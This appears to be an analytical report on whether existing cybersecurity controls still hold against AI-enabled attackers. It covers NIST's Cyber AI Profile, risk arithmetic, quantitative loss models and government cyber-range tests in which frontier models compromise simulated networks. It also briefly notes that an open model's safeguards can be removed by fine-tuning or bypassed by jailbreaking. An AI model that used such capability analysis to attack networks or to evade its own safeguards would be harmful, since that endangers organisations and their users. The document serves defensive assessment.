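Unlike these three tools, NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) was designed with AI attackers in mind, and it starts from the outcomes defenders want. It covers what AI changes in each of the 106 subcategories of CSF 2.0, separately for three focus areas: securing AI (Secure), defending with AI (Defend) and withstanding AI attacks (Thwart).

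Each subcategory has three proposed priorities, one per focus area, and any AI-specific advice. Priority 1 (high) marks the outcomes an organisation should typically address first, and priority 2 (moderate) marks those that come next. Priority 3 (foundational) marks outcomes that are generally important but may be less urgent. NIST stresses that foundational does not mean low priority, and that the numbers do not indicate how hard an outcome is to achieve.

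The Thwart column is the one that bears on existing controls. Megas and colleagues expect AI-enabled attacks to differ from others in their speed and scale, in how easily attackers can launch them, and in how well they adapt. A count of the column gives the following totals:

| CSF function | Rows | Priority 1 | Priority 2 | Priority 3 | Only "standard practices apply" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
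| Govern | 31 | 3 | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Identify | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Protect | 22 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Detect | 11 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Respond | 13 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Recover | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 106 | 24 | 44 | 38 | 39 |

In 39 of the 106 rows, the only advice is that standard cybersecurity practices apply. Another 34 rows have the same phrase with a reason or a pointer to other guidance, and the remaining 33 have their own advice. The phrase appears in every priority 3 row, but also in 8 of the 24 priority 1 rows.

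A control can be standard practice and still be high priority. The row on choosing and planning responses to risk (ID.RA-06) has priority 1 because AI raises the risk for every organisation and makes attacks easier to carry out, while the controls stay the same. That is reasonable if it means that organisations need the same controls, but it leaves open how they should set them. For example, patching within 30 days and patching within three days are both standard practice, but 30 days may now be too slow.

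Three-quarters of the priority 1 rows concern outcomes that come before an attack (Govern, Identify and Protect), and none concerns recovery. Keeping tested backups, which CSF 2.0 places under Protect, has priority 3. An organisation that expects AI to get more intruders past its outer defences could reasonably reverse that order, because it would need its backups more often.

### Four rows in detail

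The Profile also lists SP 800-53 controls for each subcategory. Four rows show how much an assessor can get from it:

| Subcategory | Secure | Defend | Thwart | Linked SP 800-53 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GV.RM-02: risk appetite and tolerance | 2 | 2 | 1 | PM-09 |
| PR.AT-01: general staff training | 1 | 1 | 1 | AT-02, AT-03 |
| ID.RA-01: identifying vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 | 1 | RA-05 and nine others |
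| PR.PS-02: maintaining and replacing software | 3 | 3 | 1 | SI-02 and four others |

GV.RM-02 covers leaders' statements of how much risk their organisation will accept. For all three focus areas, Megas and colleagues advise revisiting the tolerance for AI risk often, as attackers' and defenders' abilities change. Under Thwart, they add only that new recommendations on risk tolerance may be necessary as AI-enabled attacks emerge. The only source they list there is DeepMind's framework, so in principle an organisation could use measured attack costs to judge how much risk it is taking.

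The Profile doesn't explain how to do that, but the patching example suggests a way. Instead of setting a fixed deadline, a hospital could write its tolerance as the maximum number of days it accepts between the first working attack and its own patch. If that maximum is five days and attackers need ten days to develop an attack, the deadline can be 15 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the deadline must be six days. The hospital can update the deadline as the evidence changes without its leaders having to change the tolerance.

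PR.AT-01 recommends that organisations make staff aware of new AI-enabled threats such as spear phishing (phishing tailored to one person). PR.AT-02 adds that specialists such as incident responders need further training to recognise AI-enabled attacks, and that simulated scenarios may help. Both rows have priority 1 in the Thwart column and cite ATT&CK's "User Training" mitigation. The priority shows that NIST considers training important, but not that trained people can spot a good AI-written message. Elsewhere in the draft, Megas and colleagues also call for automated defences to strengthen email and authentication.

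The ID.RA-01 row comes closest to challenging an existing control. Because AI-enabled attacks could exploit software flaws, Megas and colleagues conclude that organisations must find and resolve flaws faster than previous policies required, but they do not say how much faster. The row links to RA-05 and two mitigations from the hospital example, "Vulnerability Scanning" and "Update Software".

PR.PS-02, which covers maintaining software, shows why it helps to separate the focus areas. NIST gives it priority 3 for organisations considering their own AI systems or their AI-based defences, but priority 1 for those considering attackers who use AI, because such attackers could target insecure, untested or unmaintained code. NIST recommends additional scanning and replacement.

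Assessors have to read the last two rows together. The patching control, SI-02, appears under PR.PS-02, while the advice to resolve flaws faster and the "Update Software" mitigation appear under ID.RA-01. An assessor who looked up only SI-02 would find a high priority but no suggestion that the patching deadline might be too long.

### How far the links and priorities can be trusted

NIST acknowledges that setting the priorities is subjective and relies on observations in the field, expert judgement or both. One sign of this in the draft is that the rows on managing credentials (PR.AA-01) and on tying them to verified identities (PR.AA-02) give the same reason in the same words, that AI lowers the barrier to gaining access, yet the first has priority 1 and the second priority 2. The draft is also supposed to give a reason for every priority of 1 or 2, but four of the priority 2 rows in the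 Thwart column have none, and three of the priority 1 rows only refer readers to the Defend column.

Megas and colleagues offer the Profile's priorities as a starting point, which organisations may raise, lower or replace with a different scheme. That is reasonable for a document that has to serve both a bank and a village clinic, but it means a company cannot defend a decision merely by citing a priority of 1 or 3 in the draft. The company needs its own reason, ideally one that refers to a measured capability.

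Megas and colleagues copied the SP 800-53 control entries unchanged from an existing NIST crosswalk to CSF 2.0, and used the same entries for all three focus areas. NIST has therefore reconsidered how urgent each outcome is, but not which controls deliver it. Only 16 of the 106 Thwart rows name particular ATT&CK mitigations, and all 16 are under Identify and Protect. The row on protecting networks from unauthorised access (PR.IR-01) recommends multi-factor authentication and zero trust, which means not trusting users or devices just because they are inside the network. It doesn't mention ATT&CK's "Network Segmentation" mitigation.

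Some of the cited evidence also fits poorly. The Thwart row on keeping logs (PR.PS-04) has priority 1 because monitoring has to cope with the speed and scale of AI-enabled attacks. However, its only AI-specific reference is a NIST guide to attacks on machine-learning systems, which is about securing AI rather than defending against AI-enabled attacks. About 40 other Thwart rows have a placeholder for future suggestions instead of references. This is normal in a preliminary draft, but assessors should not assume that every entry in the table is backed by evidence.

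A crosswalk shows the assessor what to inspect, but it can't reveal the forgotten server that nobody patches. The Profile offers a remedy in its row on security tests and exercises (ID.IM-02), where Megas and colleagues suggest that organisations consider AI-assisted tools for penetration testing, which means attacking their own systems with permission. Such a test checks the control as it is, including its exceptions and mistakes.

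A map of past attacks can also miss new ones. ATT&CK and the CIS model both start from attacks that have already happened, so if an AI model invents a method outside the catalogue, the assessor has nothing to look up. This limitation has mattered less so far because attackers have mostly used AI for familiar work. Many of the 12,000 attempts that Google catalogued were mundane, and an exploit that a model wrote in an hour still falls under T1190. D3FEND's artefacts offer some help with new methods. The Profile's row on threat intelligence (ID.RA-02) also helps by advising organisations to learn from academic papers on AI and from penetration tests, although that row has only priority 3 under Thwart.

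For existing controls, the more immediate gap is that crosswalks do not record the speed or cost of an attack. If AI makes a known technique a hundred times cheaper, the links in the table stay the same, and an assessor who relies on the table alone will miss that the control may have lost most of its value. To catch such changes, assessors need each link to also record the control assumption behind it, the latest evidence on that assumption, and the date when someone last checked the control in practice.

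NIST discussed the draft with government, industry and academic participants in January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the main themes as governance, the stability of the Profile over time, the ways AI systems can be attacked, consistent terms for AI, more specific guidance based on risk, and AI-enabled defence. Participants also wanted aids such as worked use cases. The requests for specific guidance and use cases address a real weakness, since a row that recommends only standard practice gives a small organisation little to act on. They are harder to reconcile with stability, because the more specific a row becomes, for instance by naming a number of days, the sooner it goes out of date.

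Outside the workshop, two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Hacking Policy Council, supported creating a Profile in their written response, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Coalition Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile*. NIST (2026) then announced three online working sessions for the spring. The first was to clarify how the Profile presents its priorities and considerations, the second to strengthen the technical content on AI agents and zero trust, and the third to explore formats for different readers.

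### Control overlays for AI systems

NIST is also developing the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), which are easy to confuse with the Profile. An overlay adapts a general set of controls to a particular situation, for example by adding controls or making some stricter. The Profile arranges its advice by CSF outcomes and covers all three focus areas, whereas COSAiS works directly with SP 800-53 controls and covers AI systems that an organisation builds or uses. Megas and colleagues list its planned use cases as adapting and using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, and using AI agents, alone or in groups.

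Suppose the hospital introduces an AI agent that books appointments. A COSAiS overlay could help the hospital decide which records the agent may open and how to log its actions. For attacks on the appointment website, the hospital still needs the Thwart column, the ATT&CK crosswalk and evidence about attackers' speed. Both kinds of guidance apply if an attacker takes over the agent, because the hospital then has a compromised AI system inside its network.

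Much of NIST's other work on AI and security also concerns securing AI systems. The agenda in its *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) includes a panel on NIST projects such as adversarial machine learning, identities for AI agents and secure development of AI software.

### Using AI to draft the analysis

Mapping an organisation's documents to 106 subcategories is slow work, and some organisations already hand part of it to generative AI. In August 2026, NIST released a draft quick-start guide to using AI for CSF analysis and reporting. It contains sample prompts and, as Vance (2026), in *NIST Releases Draft Guide for AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Framework Analysis*, reports, simulated files from a fictitious company on which readers can practise. The guide has three use cases:

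1. Policy review: the AI compares the organisation's cybersecurity policy, strategy and risk governance with the CSF outcomes. One sample prompt has it sort areas into aligned, partially aligned, misaligned and not addressed.
2. Current-state profile: the AI matches documents and interview notes to the outcomes, writes down its assumptions and records gaps in the evidence.
3. Target-state profile: the AI uses internal and industry references to draft the outcomes that the organisation wants to reach. It can also flag places where the stated risk priorities conflict with the chosen targets.

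The second use case is the most relevant to evaluating controls against AI attackers, because the assumptions behind controls often go unrecorded. If the AI has to list its assumptions, a reviewer may notice that the patching policy depends on an unchecked belief about attackers. But the AI may list only assumptions about the documents, so the reviewer would have to ask explicitly for assumptions about attackers.

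According to MeriTalk, NIST warns that the examples are not methods of assessment or assurance. Qualified staff should review the AI's output before anyone uses it for a decision, and users remain responsible for checking the inputs, assumptions and results. Before submitting anything sensitive, they should also check how an AI tool stores data, who can see it and whether the provider trains on it. A finished current-state profile is sensitive because it is in effect a list of the organisation's weak points.

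The warning about assurance reflects a limit that better models alone will not remove, because in all three use cases the AI works from what people have written or said. If the policy promises patches within 30 days, a model can correctly mark it as aligned with PR.PS-02 even if the appointment server was last patched two years ago. Discovering the missed patches requires scanning the server.

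## How much protection does a control lose?

How much protection a control loses when AI improves attacks depends on how the control stops attackers in the first place.

A friction control makes an attack slow, tedious or expensive, while a barrier control, if built and configured correctly, blocks a step of the attack no matter how much effort the attacker makes.

Security teams have long relied on attacks being costly. SpecterOps' *Mythos, Machine-Speed Exploitation, and the Growing Importance of Identity Attack Paths* (2026) says they assumed attackers would need time to find a flaw and expertise to turn it into a reliable exploit. Netwrix's *Mythos and the cost of attacking* (2026) sums up twenty years of defence as making attacks so expensive that attackers move on, and argues that cheap AI undermines this approach. Both companies sell security products, but simple arithmetic is enough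 to check the economics. Suppose a criminal expects to make $5,000 from a small clinic but would need $20,000 worth of labour to break in. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, the clinic becomes worth attacking even though its controls haven't changed.

Using AI to repeat an attack more times doesn't help against a barrier with no known flaw. But AI can shorten the time until someone finds one. Mythos Preview, for example, found a bug that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. Once a flaw is found, the barrier can fail overnight for everyone who uses the same product, whereas a control that relies on making attacks laborious usually weakens gradually.

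### Controls that are hard to classify

A rate limit, such as five password guesses an hour per account, slows attackers down, but it differs from a cost-based control because the server sets the pace. An attacker with more money or a better model still gets no more guesses on that account. Five an hour is 43,800 a year, which is far too few to guess a long random password but plenty to guess a common one. An attacker can also try one common password on each of ten thousand accounts without reaching the limit on any of them. The limit therefore protects best if the organisation also bans common passwords and counts guesses across all accounts.

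Code obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that people struggle to read it, protects the program only by adding work for the attacker. The program still has to run, so an attacker who keeps at it long enough can work out what it does, and AI models can keep at tedious work. Keeping code on a company's own servers probably still hinders AI attackers. Aikido, which sells AI penetration tests, reports from 1,000 of them that tests with the source code found seven times as many critical and high-severity issues as tests with limited access to it, although the two groups of tests may have covered different kinds of software.

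Segmentation restricts traffic between parts of a network. If the firewall lets no traffic through from the web server to the patient records, an intruder on the web server cannot reach the records directly. But real networks tend to have exceptions, such as a backup server connected to both sides or an administrator who uses one password everywhere. Finding these exceptions is tedious, so part of the protection comes from the effort an attack takes. Researchers use cyber ranges to measure how much of that protection AI agents can overcome.

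Hardware security keys come closest to a pure barrier. The key signs each login with a secret that never leaves the device, and the signature works only for the website's real address. Someone who falls for a perfect copy of the login page therefore doesn't give the attacker a signature that works on the real site, however many phishing emails the attacker sends or how convincing they are. But if the help desk replaces lost keys after a phone call, attackers can try to trick the help desk instead.

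Security companies disagree about how much protection friction still provides. Sophos claims that its product makes exploiting a flaw much harder, not that it keeps every attacker out, and maintains that defenders win by adding such friction. TrustedSec's *Mythos memory loss and the part infosec keeps missing* looks back at earlier waves of cheap attacks, such as when criminals could rent ready-made browser exploits for very little. Those waves receded when changes to the underlying systems made the attacks less profitable, for example when vulnerable browser plugins disappeared and Windows gained new protections.

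Controls that make attack attempts fail lose less protection than controls that only slow the attempts down. For example, Linux's layered defenses are imperfect, but they kept Mythos Preview from exploiting the remote vulnerabilities it had found.

### One chance in a thousand, many times over

A hypothetical attack shows what persistence does to a control that works most of the time. The attack has three steps, which succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, each given that the attacker has completed the one before. One attempt at the whole attack succeeds with probability

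p = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, as with Gemini's repeated attempts at a challenge.

| | p | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controls | 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| One step ten times harder | 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
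| A sound barrier at one step | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A human team that could afford 100 attempts had about a 9.5% chance of getting in. If AI makes attempts ten times cheaper, the same budget pays for 1,000, and the attacker will probably get in. A control that makes any one step ten times less likely to succeed brings the chance back to 9.5%. This works because, when p is small, the overall chance depends almost entirely on N × p, the number of attempts times the probability that each succeeds. Limiting the attacker to 100 attempts would have the same effect. So an organisation can make up for cheaper attempts by hardening whichever step is easiest, even if AI weakened a control at a different step.

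The same arithmetic limits what testers can conclude from failed attacks. If p is 0.001, a tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no success and may mistake a control that enough attempts would defeat for a barrier. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that a score of zero does not mean the true probability is zero, even though the usual standard error formula also gives zero in that case. After 100 independent failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on p is still about 3%. To show that a control is a barrier, an assessor needs an argument about how the control works as well as a run of failed attacks.

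### When attempts are not independent

An attacker who repeats an attempt often fails again for the same reason. Suppose the chance that an attempt succeeds, p, averages 0.001 across 100 companies, but 99 of them are immune and one attempt in ten succeeds against the other. An attacker who picks a company at random and tries 1,000 times there has a 1% chance of succeeding at least once. Putting the average p into the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^1000, wrongly gives 63%. For a given average p, this kind of correlation always lowers the chance of at least one success. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) sets out the correct method, which is to calculate the chance for each possible value of p and then average the results.

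*UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough correction for cases where the spread of p is unknown. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two attempts, N attempts count as about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.01, 1,000 attempts count as 91, and the chance of success in the example falls from 63% to 8.7%. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, here 100, however many attempts the attacker makes.

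An AI agent's repeated attempts at the same task are correlated. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on ordinary banking work, gave each model eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. Anthropic's Opus passed six tasks on every attempt and failed eight tasks on every attempt. With its average success rate of at least a third, it would have failed only about one task on all eight attempts if the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent. Attempts at an attack may be more or less correlated than attempts at a banking task, but an assessor who puts a model's average success rate on a benchmark into the formula for a thousand attempts will probably overstate the danger to any one network.

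When an attacker targets many companies, correlation doesn't change the average number of victims. A thousand companies attacked once each, with an average p of 0.001, suffer one successful attack on average. But if they all run the same software, there are usually no victims and, in rare cases, a great many at once, which is worse for insurers and for anyone planning an emergency response.

Other departures from independence help the attacker. An agent that learns from each failure raises its p. More importantly, an intruder may not have to start again after a setback. In the three-step example, an attacker who returns to the beginning after every failure needs about 1,550 tries at individual steps, on average. An attacker who keeps each foothold and retries only the failed step needs 2 + 10 + 50 = 62. Detecting and evicting intruders is therefore worth far more than you would estimate from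 the three probabilities alone, because it forces them to start over.

### What the attacker could already do

Even an accurate success rate doesn't show how much of the danger is new. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to estimate marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds to what was there before. They wrote about open models, whose weights anyone can download, but the method suits any new capability. It has six steps:

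1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the new models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence of risk beyond what existing tools allow and existing defences stop.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also applied the steps to automated vulnerability detection. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it crashes, and free attack toolkits such as Metasploit. Defenders could use the same tools, and they layered their defences so that one flaw did not expose everything. The team knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws, and concluded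 that the marginal risk was low.

That was a reasonable judgement in early 2024, but it depended on the assumptions listed in its sixth step. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The last assumption needs checking after the jump in exploit development in 2026.

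One objection to taking today's defences and tools as the baseline is that small increases compound. If each new model raises the risk by 10% over its predecessor, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times what it was. An assessor can detect this cumulative increase by also comparing every model with the baseline from a fixed date, such as when the organisation last set its patching deadline.

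A comparison made on release day can also miss what people do with a model later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that users can remove an open model's safeguards by training it further, and that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if the model remains easy to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safeguards). It recommends setting explicit triggers for a new evaluation.

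Defences also improve. The Frontier Model Forum expects some of today's advanced capabilities to become common defensive practice, in which case a baseline of current defences overstates the future risk. But a clinic that replaces its software every ten years gets little benefit from a defence that a bank adopts this year. Kapoor and colleagues' fifth step allows for new defences, and an assessor should count only those that the organisation is likely to install in time.

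The most serious limitation of using marginal risk to assess a control is that it leaves out the risk that existed before the new model. If criminals could already get past a control with ordinary tools, the model adds little marginal risk, but the control is still broken. Marginal risk is a reasonable measure for a developer deciding whether to release a model, but a hospital has to know how much risk remains in total.

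### From benchmark scores to dollars

Quantitative risk models try to estimate that total. SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, built nine of them, which Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each covers one kind of attacker, target and method, from amateurs who send phishing emails to state agencies that spy on governments. Annual loss is the product of four factors:

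loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

The team first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, mostly from data that predate criminals' wide use of it. Experts then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Each expert gave a best guess, a plausible range and a confidence level. A computer then drew values from those ranges many thousands of times and multiplied them together each time to produce a range of possible losses.

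The model published in the most detail covers ransomware groups of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in public-facing software. The groups steal data, encrypt the companies' systems and demand payment. The table gives the most likely value for some inputs, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

| Input | No useful AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every benchmark task |
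|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Initial access succeeds | 60% (25–90) | 66% (18–93) | 77% (25–92) |
| Malicious code runs | 50% (20–90) | 61% (10–92) | 60% (23–90) |
| Intruder gains higher privileges | 70% (25–90) | 76% (18–95) | 82% (26–95) |
| Intruder spreads to other machines | 65% (50–80) | 70% (45–86) | 71% (46–89) |

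Multiplying the most likely values for all the steps gives an attack without AI a 6.4% chance of success. A successful attack costs about $815,000, of which $650,000 is recovery and the rest is the average ransom, counting victims who refuse to pay. Ten groups making 200 attempts each would cause about $102 million in losses a year.

The same calculation with the other two columns gives success rates of about 11% and 14%. AI makes no single step dramatically easier, but the small gains multiply across steps. Successful attacks rise from about 130 a year to 280 and then 620.

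In the computer simulation, the most likely annual loss is $103 million for the AI of late 2025, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. For AI that solves every task, it is $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The small gap between the $103 million and the $102 million above does not mean that AI adds nothing, because the two figures are calculated differently. The $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, while the $102 million is a product of best guesses, and these can differ even when the inputs are the same.

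Some of the uncertainty comes from the baseline. The team arrived at ten groups by starting with an estimated 700 partners of ransomware gangs, then narrowing that number by the share with the right size, choice of victim and method. The number of attempts is also largely an inference, because criminals don't publish their failures.

The AI columns are also uncertain because Murray and colleagues obtained them from a language model that simulated five experts. Nine human experts estimated the same scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total losses, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. They also made mistakes, and one gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without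 noticing.

In the models, AI of late 2025 raises the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and lowers it in two. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the narrower ranges those experts gave. When an estimate is skewed, a narrower range can cut off its long upper tail and so lower the average. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and an assessor should treat the two decreases as likely artefacts.

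A company can still use this structure with its own figures. At a 6.4% success rate and $815,000 per success, each attempt costs the victim about $52,000 on average. If AI raises the success rate to 11%, the average cost rises to about $89,000, and the $37,000 increase is one measure of the protection existing controls have lost. A new control that halves the intruder's chance of spreading to other machines would reduce that average to about $45,000.

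### Objections, and a second model

SaferAI's follow-up post, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, lists the main weaknesses of the risk models. They hold defences constant while AI improves and treat the factors as independent, and nobody has yet checked the models against records of real incidents. Some factors are also poorly matched to their benchmarks. For example, the team used Cybench to estimate success at extortion because it includes cryptography puzzles, although these have little to do with negotiating a ransom.

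A commenter on the post objects that the multiplication omits the most important reactions. Many more criminals will attempt an attack if it becomes very profitable, and companies will spend more on defence if losses mount. The commenter would rather ask experts directly for the total damage, since they can take such reactions into account. SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier and that a single total would hide which factor they disagree about. It concedes that the biggest drawback of its approach is probably that the models are static, and it would like to use direct estimates as a check.

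Halstead and Righetti used both methods in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), a report for the research organisation GovAI. The report covers worms that spread by themselves and destroy data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. They identify the bottleneck as an "elite exploit", which spreads without any user action, gives extensive control of a machine and works on widely used software. There was a natural experiment in April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits of this kind that the NSA had developed. Both worms used them within two months.

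In the survey, cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters compared a world where AI stopped improving with one where AI, with no safeguards on the models, enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. The step-by-step model put the added damage from the first major worm at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Direct estimates suggested that the overall risk would grow three- to fivefold. Both methods indicated a large increase, but only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and they disagreed widely about how capable mid-level attackers are and how willing states would be to release a worm.

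The survey also shows how quickly such inputs go out of date. The median expert expected AI to reach the threshold in 2031, and the median forecaster expected this in 2029. Both groups answered before Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now consider the dates conservative. The damage estimates may stay valid longer than the forecasts because they describe what would happen once attackers had the capability, whenever that is.

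### Faster, cheaper or more skilled?

To decide which controls to change, an assessor needs to know how the attacker has improved, which a higher success rate or a larger loss doesn't show.

| Attacker becomes | Evidence | Controls likely to weaken first |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | Less time from start to success, at the same cost and success rate | Patching deadlines; alerts that wait for a person |
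| Cheaper | Lower cost per success, counting failed attempts and human checking | Obfuscation; reliance on being too small to attack |
| More skilled | Success at tasks that defeated earlier attackers whatever their budget | Barriers with undiscovered flaws; layered protections against exploits |

Murray and colleagues separate AI's effect on the probability of success from its effect on the number of attacks. That helps, but attackers make more attempts whether attacks become faster or cheaper, so it isn't possible to tell from the number of attacks alone which changed. The test results therefore have to include separate figures for time and money.

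It is harder to tell whether a new model makes attackers more skilled or only makes their attacks cheaper. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 produced two. If the attempts were independent, someone could have matched Mythos Preview by running Opus 4.6 about 90 times as often, and the improvement would only be a lower cost per exploit. If both of Opus 4.6's successes came from one unusually easy flaw, no number of extra runs would have closed the gap. Testers can find out by giving the older model a much larger budget. If it keeps exploiting new flaws, the newer model is mainly cheaper, but if its successes level off, the newer model can do something the older one can't.

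Records of real attacks are more ambiguous, because attackers change their habits for many reasons. Murray and colleagues cite figures from the security company Secureworks showing that the average time ransomware groups spent inside a network before striking fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to less than 24 hours in 2023, before criminals used AI widely. Secureworks thought that the groups were hurrying to avoid detection and had switched to simpler operations, and that some newer groups were less skilled than their predecessors. A hospital that takes two days to respond to an alert needs to respond faster in any case, but the faster attacks gave it no reason to think that its barriers had weakened.

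## Do ordinary network defences still stop an AI attacker?

In 2026, cyber agencies in several countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance advised organisations that security fundamentals were still the best protection against attackers who use AI. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) that effective security controls were still the best defence. The UK government recommended the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. In April, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) concluded that existing controls still slowed AI attackers if organisations had implemented them properly.

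In this advice, the agencies claim only that the same controls still matter, not that organisations already run them well enough. New Zealand's centre asked organisations to check that their defences were still fit for purpose, and ASD expected AI to require more than getting the fundamentals right. Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that AI had not created new ways to attack. But he added that far too many organisations and supply chains rested on weak foundations, as reported in Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*.

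### A 32-step attack with nobody watching

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. According to The Decoder, the network has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate parts of the network), and the model starts without login credentials and has to find flaws, steal credentials and move from machine to machine.

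In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported ten attempts per model, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the attack's 32 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished in 2 of 10.

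The ranking of the two leading models is uncertain because each made only ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten and 3% to 56% for two. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported three successes in ten attempts for GPT-5.5 and six in ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

An AI attempt costs much less than an expert's time. In a later AISI test, OpenAI's newest model cost about $2.30 per million tokens, so an attempt using 100 million tokens would cost $230. If three attempts in ten succeed, each success costs less than $800. Twenty hours of an expert's work costs about $5,000 at the salary in Google DeepMind's cost survey. The comparison is rough because prices differ between models, but the gap is large.

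The Last Ones test network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The result is little evidence for or against the claim that security fundamentals work, because the network lacked several of them.

### A hardened network, still with nobody watching

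On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's NCSC helped review its security design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the corporate, management and research systems each have their own accounts. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and software on the machines automatically blocks known malicious activity. AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

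The models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but even that is far above any rate AISI had reported in the spring.

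The models' methods also weaken one argument for the fundamentals. ASD reasoned in April that AI speeds up the discovery and use of flaws without introducing new techniques. In Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, tested them, built their own tools and devised new techniques for the obstacles they met. Help Net Security reports that AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A defence that recognises known techniques may miss a new one, but removing an unnecessary service from the network helps against both.

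Several defences were still missing. Nobody monitored the network, and neither people nor AI responded to incidents. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation. The machines had no patches from September 2026 or later. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards, which attackers using a commercial service would first have to bypass.

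In other ways, Zero Energy may have been harder to attack than an ordinary company, because it had no real users and none of the neglected old systems that build up in most networks. Peter Haigh, the deputy chief technology officer of the UK's NCSC, said it may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh did not think the test proved that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he considered it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own. For those companies, the security fundamentals as currently practised would not be adequate.

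Careful hardening still helps against an AI attacker. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model attacked off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. It solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none at the highest difficulty level and did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

### What failed in real attacks

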